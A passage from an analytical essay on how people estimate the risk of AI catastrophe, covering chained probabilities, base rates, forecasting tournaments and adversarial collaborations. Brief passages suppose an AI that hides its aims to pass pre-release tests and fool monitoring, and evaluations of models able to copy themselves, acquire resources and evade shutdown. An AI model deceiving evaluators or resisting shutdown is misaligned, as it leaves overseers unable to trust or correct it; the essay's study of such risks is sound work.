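This is a sensible check but a weak one, because he already knew his answer and tried to keep his numbers consistent. He says he had got used to thinking in six steps. Giving the short version to some people and the long version to others, as Tversky and Koehler did with causes of death, would be more informative. If the long version produced much lower estimates, the number of steps would be partly responsible.

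### Adding up routes to disaster

Some people who worry about AI think of the risk as a list of separate dangers. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model conjunctive if disaster requires several conditions together, and disjunctive if any one of several is enough. It gives Carlsmith's model as an example of a conjunctive model and that of Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, as an example of a disjunctive one. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5% but considers that figure much too low.

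If there are n independent routes to disaster, each with probability p, then:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If four independent routes to catastrophe each have a 5% chance, the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. With twenty routes, it is 64%. A long list of routes can mislead in the same way as a long chain of steps, because people who hesitate to give a necessary step 99% may also hesitate to give a far-fetched route 0.1%, and put it at 5% to be safe. If each of the twenty routes had a 0.1% chance, the total would be only 2%.

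The routes may also overlap. Suppose that all four require a powerful AI with the wrong goals, that there is a 10% chance of one existing, and that each route then has a 50% chance of succeeding. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but together they come to:

0.10 × (1 − 0.5⁴) = 9.4%

This is about half of 18.5%, and adding more routes of this kind could never raise the total above 10%. If the four routes always succeeded or failed together, the total would be 5%. So the items on a long list of ways AI could kill everyone may mostly be versions of the same danger.

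If a disaster requires a chain of steps, the failure of any one of them prevents it. Someone who wants to make disaster look likely can therefore split survival into steps instead. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a deliberately bad example. To survive superintelligent AI for a hundred years, humanity must survive each year in turn. If 99% feels reasonable for any one year, the chance of surviving all hundred is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, which makes the chance of catastrophe 63%. The 99% sounds cautious, but the calculation includes no evidence about AI to support it.

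Lifland, the *AI 2027* co-author, raises a related concern in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thinks how Carlsmith divides up the risk may bias readers towards low estimates, because Carlsmith asks how we might avoid catastrophe rather than how we could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. People who have to describe such a state may notice requirements they would otherwise take for granted. But whichever question people start with, their estimates of catastrophe and survival have to add up to 100%, and at least one estimate is wrong if they don't.

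Ways to prevent a catastrophe can overlap, just as ways to reach one can. If two safeguards each fail 30% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail 9% of the time, but if the same fault defeats both, that rises to 30%. An AI that hid its aims could cause this kind of shared failure, because it might pass the tests before release and also behave well under monitoring afterwards.

### The dispute over a 2.6% estimate

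A recent exchange about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shows these problems in practice. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and estimated the risk posed by AI with the wrong goals by listing five things that could prevent disaster. Harms paraphrased the list in a long reply and checked the paraphrase with the blogger.

| What could prevent the disaster | Chance that it does, if the earlier ones don't | Chance of catastrophe still remaining |
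|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could seize power | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes it safe | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find other methods that make it safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| People catch AIs behaving dangerously, shut them down and ban them | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Harms accuses Bentham's Bulldog of all three errors in the multiple-stage fallacy. Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the charge and said he was "explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages". He also contrasted his case with Silver's, in which a candidate who had passed the first three stages would very likely pass the rest. Harms replies that people can say they are conditioning on earlier failures without doing so.

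His best evidence is the overlap between the second and third stages. Together they imply a 91% chance that some method makes the AI safe, and Harms asks why they are separate. The third stage, which covers new methods, applies only if ordinary training has already failed. Yet the blogger's reasons for optimism about new methods include steering an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the behaviour they want, and this is already part of ordinary training. If people were asked only whether any method will make the AI safe, they might well answer 70% rather than 91%. With the other figures unchanged, the risk would be 8.6% instead of 2.6%.

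A reader's correction strengthens this objection. Harms thought the second stage was about one technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare an AI's answers and developers train it to give the preferred kind. A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the LessWrong version of the reply, argued that the blogger was using the technique's name for current methods in general. Harms accepted that he might have misread it and that much of his criticism of that stage might fail. But if the second stage covers all current methods, the third stage can cover only new ones, and even more of the reasons given for it have already been used.

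The objection about missing routes only partly succeeds. Harms mentions people using AI to do harm, but Bentham's Bulldog estimated that risk separately, at 8%, so the 2.6% was not his total for AI. A better example is a world in which nearly all powerful AIs are safe but a single dangerous one takes humanity hostage. The second stage, as Harms paraphrases it, requires only that the large majority be safe, so this disaster could happen even if that stage succeeds.

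Harms criticizes the blogger's reluctance to use high numbers, quoting his remark that there is considerable uncertainty about many steps "if we take the outside view on each step". An outside view is an estimate based on similar cases rather than on the details of the case at hand. Harms is right that this is a poor way to assign probabilities to a chain of steps, because if every step gets a moderate number by default, the result depends mainly on how many steps someone chose to list. But the blogger gave specific reasons at most steps, so this objection applies more to that remark than to his estimate as a whole.

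Harms then builds his own chain against the fourth stage. For a warning to save humanity, he says, an AI must be frightening, and people must notice, unite to stop it, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. If each step has an 80% chance, all five together have a 33% chance, well below the blogger's 60%.

A LessWrong commenter objected that if doom needs many steps, survival needs only one of them to fail. That is true of the argument as a whole, but a particular way of surviving can still have several requirements. Harms's chain has a different problem, because it makes the errors he criticizes. His own paraphrase of the stage requires a ban that lasts until researchers can make AI safe, not a permanent one. And people are more likely to unite against an AI once it has frightened everyone. At 90% a step, the same chain gives 59%, almost exactly the blogger's figure. Even if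 Harms's 33% were right, the overall risk would rise only from 2.6% to 4.4%.

Most of the disagreement is about whether anyone can make powerful AI safe. Harms thinks that training on human approval basically cannot produce a safe AI, because it teaches the AI to please people rather than to do what is good for them. Bentham's Bulldog thinks today's methods will probably work. If the second and third stages were certain to fail, the blogger's remaining figures would give a 29% chance of catastrophe. The two writers' estimates would stay far apart even if they agreed on how many stages to use.

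The book and the blogger also answer somewhat different questions. The book's title is about what happens if someone builds superintelligent AI, and Harms says that anyone who avoids disaster through a ban is agreeing with the book, not refuting it. If people build the AI and nobody stops it, the blogger's first and fourth stages drop out, and his chance of catastrophe becomes 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 7%. That is nearly three times his headline figure but still far below the certainty in the book's title.

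### Anxious chains and argued ones

The man who made a mistake on his tax return also had a chain of five steps, but he never multiplied the probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tax office has a 30% chance of noticing the mistake and, if it does, a 60% chance of fining him. Suppose also that a fine has a 20% chance of leaving him unable to pay the rent, and that if it does, he has a 25% chance of having to move in with his brother. The chance that the mistake leads to him moving in with his brother is then 0.9%. If he dreads that outcome as though it were likely, he has treated every step as certain when each was only possible.

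An argument made of a chain of steps needs evidence for each one. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as separate claims, including that some AI systems will develop the wrong goals, that some of those systems will seek power, and that this will leave humanity permanently disempowered. Evidence for one claim may not support the next. For example, an experiment in which a chatbot pursues the wrong goal doesn't show that it could defeat an army. An anxious person may let alarm about one step carry over to the others, and a calm person may do the same with reassurance. Bentham's Bulldog did the latter when he cited the same training methods as grounds for optimism at two stages.

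It also helps to check whether someone considers how the chain could stop before disaster. The man with the tax return doesn't ask whether he could pay the fine in instalments. Carlsmith, by contrast, expects smaller failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps bans, and he points to nuclear power and human cloning as technologies that people have chosen to use less than they could. He then explains why these responses might fail, for example if AI improves too quickly or if cautious companies lose out to reckless ones. He factors these considerations into his probabilities instead of just mentioning them.

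Confidence should fall as a chain gets longer, unless the added steps are certain. Carlsmith's estimate falls from 65% after the first step to 5% after the last. Yudkowsky avoids giving a probability of doom, but Harms guesses that he is about 99% sure of catastrophe if someone builds a strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in making it safe. If that conclusion depended on five uncertain steps, each would need a probability of about 99.8%. That much confidence is mathematically possible, but it requires either overwhelming evidence for each step or many routes to the same disaster. Harms argues that there are many routes, because humanity's hold on power is vulnerable from many directions, so it matters how much those directions overlap.

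People who are nearly certain of safety have the same problem. Three safeguards that each work nine times out of ten together work 99.9% of the time if they fail independently, but only 90% of the time if any deception that defeats one defeats all three.

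## Which base rate applies to an event without precedent?

Good forecasters usually estimate each probability in a chain by starting with a base rate and adjusting it for whatever is unusual about the case. This is hard for an AI catastrophe, because nobody has built an AI system that surpasses people at everything and humans have never gone extinct. Both sides use base rates anyway. Critics point to the many predictions of doom that did not come true, and worried people point to what happened to other species when humans arrived.

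### What each reference class implies

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble and estimated how often each kind leads to extinction. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) The figures below cover fifty years, and the averages give less weight to the measures he found less credible.

| Kind of past case | What the figure measures | Average | Range |
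|---|---|---|---|
| Species that met a much more capable one | Share that went extinct | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% |
| Asteroids, supernovae, bioterrorism and other recognized threats | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% |

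The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest, and even a single class can give very different answers. For species, Freitas-Groff reports an average of 6.7% but a geometric mean, which large values influence less, of 0.5%. The species data include large animals that died out soon after humans reached them and island birds that invading mammals wiped out. He also adjusted for humans being exceptional.

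Arguments about superhuman AI mostly concern what very capable beings do to less capable ones, so they should also apply to how humans have treated other animals. But people design and test AI systems, whereas mammoths could not influence what humans were like.

The figure for inventions has a different weakness. No invention has caused human extinction, but that doesn't make the probability zero, just as a coin that has come up heads three times can still come up tails. Freitas-Groff's starting assumption leads to this rule:

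estimated chance that the next invention causes extinction = 0.5 / (number of threatening inventions so far + 1)

The rule gives 0.6% with 81 earlier inventions and 6.3% with seven. So someone who thinks AI resembles only a few earlier inventions, such as nuclear weapons, gets a higher estimate than someone who compares it with dozens, although neither list contains an extinction. The less AI has in common with earlier inventions, the less reassuring their record is. Another common starting assumption doubles the estimate for the 81 inventions to 1.2%.

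Humanity's long survival is reassuring about dangers that have always been there, such as asteroids and volcanoes, but much less so about new ones. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, or 3,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction had been 1% per century, the chance of lasting this long would have been 0.99³⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in ten trillion. At 0.01% per century, it would have been about 74%. The long-standing dangers are therefore very unlikely to cause our extinction this century. The same reasoning does not rule out a high risk from nuclear weapons, which we have lived with for only about eighty years, or from superhuman AI, which does not exist yet.

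The record is also biased because people can only examine a past that humanity survived, so they would find a record of survival even if humanity had survived by luck. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence. Freitas-Groff lists this bias among the reasons to distrust estimates based on natural threats.

### Why the choice matters so much

Most people agree that mammoths died out and that large asteroids rarely hit the Earth, but they disagree about which of these facts is relevant to AI. Someone who sees advanced AI as another product, which companies will test, sell and repair, will compare it with earlier inventions, while someone who sees it as a rival with its own goals will compare it with a new species. Both views depend on the arguments about goals and control that a base rate was supposed to let people avoid.

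New evidence doesn't quickly close the gap. Suppose one person starts from the species average and another from the recognized-threats average, and both then learn something that is ten times more likely if AI is going to cause extinction than if it isn't. The first person's estimate rises from 6.7% to about 42%, and the second's from 0.005% to about 0.05%. Their estimates still differ by a factor of more than 800, even though they agree about the evidence.

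Freitas-Groff argues that we can at least see which reference class someone must rely on to reach a given estimate. He is replying to people who consider reference classes useless here because each side just cites its favourite, a practice known as "reference-class tennis". In his figures, an estimate well above 10% needs support from the fate of other species or from the rate of serious defects in consumer products, a comparison he considers loose. An estimate well below 0.1% needs support from natural threats or from the record of AI systems so far.

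His overall range for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2070 runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Most of the reference classes don't support a chance above 50%, so anyone nearly certain of doom needs strong evidence about AI in particular. The same classes suggest that AI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources humans control now. This matters because people could permanently lose control of their future without dying out.

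### The record of failed predictions

Critics who cite failed predictions of doom are using past warnings, rather than past dangers, as their reference class. James Lewis does this in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He calls AI "the latest in a series of panics". He notes that in 1964 the *New Republic* wrote that the world had entered an age of famine, but an age of obesity followed. Writers in the early 1970s thought the Earth could not sustain 4 billion people, and it now has 8 billion. Lewis's list also includes peak oil and the zombie apocalypse.

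Predictions of human extinction should not count towards this record. They have all failed so far, but nobody would have survived to record a success. Most of Lewis's examples are disasters that many people would have survived. A famine that killed a billion people would have left billions of others to confirm the forecast, so the fact that it never came does count against the forecasters.

A bigger problem is that Lewis chose catastrophes that never occurred as his examples, and a list of failures can't show how often warnings fail. Someone who collected warnings before knowing the outcomes would also find some about wars, financial crashes and epidemics that came true. Lewis even includes a pundit who warned in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly cause tens of millions of deaths. By Lewis's figures, Covid-19 killed 7 million over three years. The pundit's number was too high, but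 a pandemic did arrive soon after the warning, so it is a poor example of a false alarm.

The warnings also differ in quality. Nobody inferred a zombie apocalypse from evidence, whereas the people who predicted famine had figures on births and harvests. They projected population growth but underestimated how much more food farmers would learn to produce. A careful person could make a similar mistake about AI by projecting that AI systems will become more capable while assuming that people's defences will stay the same.

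People prevent some disasters. Lewis accepts that nuclear war once threatened humanity's existence, and says countries have reduced the danger by dismantling their arsenals. So his own account of history includes a technology that could have ended civilization and a warning that people were right to act on.

People who give a mistaken warning can always claim that it prevented the disaster. To support that claim, they need to show that the warning led someone to take action that would have stopped the disaster. If people usually deal with dangers in time, that is a reason for optimism about AI, but not a reason to do nothing, because the good record depended on people acting.

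The failed predictions do give us reason to be skeptical of alarms in general. Scary stories attract larger audiences than happy ones, as Lewis says, so people will keep telling them whether or not the danger is real. If all we know is that someone has predicted a catastrophe, we should raise our estimate of the danger very little, and be especially wary of exact dates and large death tolls.

Experts can have a motive to exaggerate too, because a danger makes the people who study it look important. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, expected this tendency to "cry wolf" to reduce specialists' advantage over generalists. They scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists predicted which countries would get nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but not changes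 to national borders. The samples were small and the forecasters had little time, but the result on nuclear weapons suggests that experts with reasons to exaggerate a danger can still know something about it.

The failed predictions can't justify a very low estimate either. If someone collected 50 serious warnings of disaster and all of them turned out to be wrong, the rule that Freitas-Groff applied to inventions would still give the next warning about a 1% chance of being right. That record is a good reason to doubt someone who says, without giving an argument, that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, but it doesn't justify putting the chance at one in a million.

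### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on any of these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider how a forecaster could convince a sceptic.

The forecaster could cite past cases, which works well when their causes resemble those of the event being forecast. Insurers' estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers they use, but that is precise enough for their purposes. Political events are harder to forecast this way, though Tetlock argues that even a Greek exit from the euro, which looked unique in 2015, belongs to wider classes such as failed negotiations and forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is far less like anything in the past. They think we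 can't use animal extinctions or the industrial revolution to predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to work out how often large ones should occur. They can also use physics to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. The risk from AI depends on how the technology progresses and how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

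Without past cases or a theory, the forecaster can only appeal to a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never reports a figure below 1%. This changes her answer on only about one question in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point each time. They calculate that telling the two forecasters apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score. So someone could have an excellent record on elections and still overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand.

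They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set these aside, arguing that anyone who wants governments to restrict people's freedom has to justify the restrictions.

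That principle is about who must prove their case, and someone can accept it without believing that the risk is low. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader agreed that governments should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asked why those policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

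The point about track records also applies to low estimates. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million when it is really 5% will never be marked down for it, because nobody would survive an extinction to score the forecast. A habit of never going below 1% can raise an estimate from one in a million to 1%, but not to 10%.

Even without a reference class, some probabilities are more reasonable than others. Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody should take seriously an unexplained estimate of an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. They are right, even though alien landings have no reference class either.

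Another reader pointed out that an estimate should specify whether it includes people's efforts to prevent the disaster. If we were certain to deflect any asteroid headed for Earth, the chance of extinction from one would be close to zero, but we would still need to do the deflecting. The risk from AI is harder to separate from prevention work, because making a system do what its users want is part of making a good product. Two people may therefore estimate AI risk differently because they assume different amounts of safety work.

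Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against people who quote the average answer to a survey as though it were a measurement of the risk. They still think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can be useful. Sarma and colleagues similarly find that trends in computing power and investment have predictive value. However, we can't infer from a forecast of computing power whether anyone will lose control of the systems that use it.

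### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Narayanan and Kapoor call the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the most elaborate and best-executed exercise in forecasting such risks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helps to run, held it from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT's release. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The rest were mostly experts on particular threats, including about 30 on AI.

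The organizers knew that forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly because forecasters wait so long to learn whether they were right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned of this problem in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the design to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then worked in separate teams. Next the organizers combined the teams, and finally each team saw what the others had predicted. People could revise their numbers at each stage and had to explain them, and they wrote more than five million words. Teammates voted for the most useful explanations, and the winners received cash. On the long-range questions, the organizers rewarded people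 for predicting one another's forecasts, because nobody would be alive to collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction.

One question was about the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the population below 5,000, by a given year. Another was about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The medians below come from Karger and Hadshar, who summarized the AI results with the institute.

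| Event | Superforecasters | Experts on that threat |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction from AI by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from nuclear war by 2100 | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, by 2100 | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The experts and the superforecasters agreed about extinction from natural causes, for which a base rate exists, but differed by a factor of about eight on extinction from AI. Karger had thought the experts might be more worried than the superforecasters about everything, but takes the agreement on natural causes as evidence that they weren't.

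The groups disagreed less about technology than about its effects. The experts expected an advanced AI system by 2046 and the superforecasters by 2060. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% or 3%. Karger suggests that people who expect new abilities to spread gradually, under regulation, will doubt that growth could be so fast. That amounts to expecting AI to behave like earlier inventions. He also reports that a later collaboration between worried and sceptical forecasters found signs of a general difference in worldview.

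Doubts about whether powerful AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100, assuming that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%.

Medians also hide a lot of disagreement within each group. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The choice of participants may also have affected the results. According to a reader's comment quoting the full report, posted on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42% of the experts had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But Karger says that three superforecasters refused to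 take part because they thought the risks weren't serious, so the remaining superforecasters may have been more worried than is typical.

The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the five AI experts who did this best, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% among the AI experts as a whole. This would be a reason to trust the lower estimates if skill at predicting other people's opinions carried over to predicting the distant future, but nobody knows whether it does. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters did better mainly because they were good at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, a small group who have discussed forecasts together a lot.

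### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
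|---|---|---|
| Their score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Their score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Their score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These results weaken the argument that the superforecasters' record in other fields is a reason to trust them on AI. But the experts' advantage may have come from expecting rapid change in general, and on climate technology that expectation made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts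 0.60 million.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule.

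This is good evidence that people should pay attention to base rates and trends. But the institute explains that the rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. A rule that predicts no change would have failed badly on the AI tests. It would also put the probability of human extinction at zero every year, and that forecast would be right every year until extinction happened.

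The organizers had hoped to learn whether more accurate forecasters worried more or less about the long term. The correlations between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So neither worried people citing the AI results nor sceptics citing the superforecasters' record have evidence that they are right about extinction. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030.

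### Do people who fear AI also fear everything else?

If some people expect disaster whatever the subject, those who rate AI risk highly should also give high estimates for unrelated dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that risk estimates in the tournament were highly correlated across topics, and that participants who gave higher figures for AI tended to give higher figures for biological threats and nuclear weapons too.

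One commenter on that announcement expected the participants most concerned about AI to be higher in neuroticism, which may act like a belief that the world is dangerous, and proposed giving everyone a personality test. Such a test could also show whether temperament explains the correlation across topics, though there are other possible explanations. Karger thinks the correlation may reflect different views about how fragile the world is, such as whether regulators usually respond well to new threats. Someone who thinks governments handle emergencies badly has a reason to worry about AI, pandemics and nuclear war at once, and might be right. The dangers are also connected, since AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Some people may also dislike writing very small numbers, and a question's wording can strengthen or weaken that dislike.

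Participants who gave low figures for AI also tended to give low figures for the other threats. If the correlation shows that some people generally expect disaster, it also shows that others generally expect things to be fine, but it doesn't show which group is closer to the truth.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that participants who argued most strongly for AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, a result that is harder for the worried side to dismiss. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when nobody can check the forecast soon.

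It also fits a more innocent explanation. People who believe that AI will become dangerous once it surpasses humans should expect the danger later, so their short-range forecasts would look ordinary even if they reasoned perfectly. Overestimating how much other people worry is clearly a mistake, but not one about AI.

The tournament gives a critic some evidence that a person's general outlook affects their estimate of AI risk, but not that the worried participants' estimates were too high.

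### When to rely on a base rate

Ignoring a base rate is a mistake when many past cases came about in much the same way as the event in question and nobody can say what makes this one different. The man with the tax return makes this mistake, because tax offices deal with errors like his all the time. So does someone who expects every new AI model to end the world, even though many earlier releases did not. If they can point to something new, such as the model's ability to copy itself to other computers and resist removal, the earlier releases are weaker evidence about this one.

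Citing a base rate is a mistake when the past cases have little in common with the event except a label. A critic makes this mistake by using a failed famine forecast from 1964 to measure the danger from AI. A worried person makes it by using the extinction of the mammoth to predict our own, because people train, test and switch off AI systems, and mammoths had no such control over humans.

People can also pick whichever reference class gives the answer they want. They can guard against this by asking whether they would accept the same kind of evidence if it pointed the other way. A critic who distrusts warnings because so many have failed should be just as wary of confident promises about new technology, since those have often failed too, as the hydrogen forecasts did. A worried person who dismisses humanity's survival record because AI is unprecedented can't rely on the record of extinct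 species without explaining why that precedent still applies.

Freitas-Groff recommends using base rates to start a discussion instead of ending it. Anyone who does this should be able to name the reference class they started from and the evidence that moved them away from it. Moving from 1% to 50% multiplies the odds by 99, so it requires evidence about a hundred times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Moving from 1% to one in a million divides the odds by about 10,000, so it requires far stronger evidence that AI is safe.

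## Do the worried and the unworried change their minds on evidence?

Anyone who can name the evidence that moved them away from a base rate should also be able to name evidence that would move them back. Unlike pathological worry, well-founded concern shrinks when such evidence appears. Suppose a nervous passenger puts the chance of a crash at one in three on every flight. If she still says one in three after thirty safe landings, she has learned nothing from them, because at that risk she would almost certainly have crashed by now.

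The same test applies to calm people. A passenger who thinks flying is perfectly safe should be able to say what would change his mind, such as smoke coming from an engine. If nothing would, his calm, like her fear, has little to do with evidence.

With an AI catastrophe nobody can count safe landings in this way, so both camps have to rely on earlier signs. Probability theory limits how they can use them. For any sign that may or may not appear:

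P(catastrophe) = P(sign) × P(catastrophe | sign) + P(no sign) × P(catastrophe | no sign)

A person's estimate of the risk today is a weighted average of the estimates they would hold after seeing a warning sign and after not seeing it. If seeing the sign would raise the estimate, not seeing it has to lower the estimate. Someone who would be more afraid if an AI system resisted shutdown must become a little less afraid if years pass and none does.

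### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such signs after its 2022 tournament left experts and superforecasters far apart on AI. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to identify what would settle their disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project in full, and their paper on it, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

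Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and nine of those were superforecasters. For the other eleven, the institute wanted people likely to put the risk above 10%. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and then looked for other AI safety researchers and for general researchers who knew the subject. The worried participants therefore came largely from one professional and social network, so their views are weak evidence about worried people elsewhere. The institute also chose people in both groups for being collaborative, which probably made both camps look more open-minded than they are.

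Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays arguing that AI could make this century decisive, and most of them put questions to AI risk experts in three seminars. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarize each other's views.

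The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously than they had expected, and one of these three went from 60% to 30%. Another participant had learned that early humans were less destructive to related species than they had thought. The person who went from 65% to 55% was no more relaxed about AI, but had come to think that an AI might take over without killing everyone, which the strict definition doesn't count. A commenter on the Forecasting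 Research Institute's summary of the project raised the same difficulty and thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general.

The sceptics moved in both directions, and their average fell slightly even though their median rose. One doubled their forecast "in light of most people being above me". Another, who had started at one in a hundred million, guessed they had a 50% chance of changing their forecast over the next seven years, almost certainly upwards. They then realized that their forecast was already too low, as the averaging rule implies, and raised it tenfold. They then raised it tenfold again, with "frankly very little in the way of logic".

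Neither group persuaded the other much. Each could list the other's best arguments in roughly the terms the other used, so misunderstanding is probably not the main reason. But they mostly exchanged arguments, which both sides largely knew already, so the exchange was a weak test of whether either side responds to evidence.

### How to score a crux

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger question. They forecast the most promising ones, nearly all of which will have answers by the end of 2030. The crux that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR or a similar organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities would conclude that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and evade shutdown outside a controlled setting.

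Rosenberg and colleagues show how they scored it with a pair of participants who appear under the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (worried) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

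Yael's answers obey the averaging rule, since 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% comes to 22.9%. To find the gap that the two should expect after 2030, the researchers need a single probability that evaluators will find the abilities. They take the geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds, which gives about 22%:

expected gap = 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

The answer should therefore bring them about one point closer. The crux closes 5.35% of the gap on the official score, which uses a logarithmic measure of disagreement. This was among the best results in the study.

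Finding the abilities would push Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael's estimate would rise by nearly eight points and Blake's by a fiftieth of a point. Their estimates converge in expectation because both think the finding is unlikely, and if the abilities are never found, most of the convergence will come from Yael, the worried one, becoming less worried.

A second score measures how much one person would learn from the answer. It compares the estimate after the answer, q, with the estimate before it, p:

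D = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

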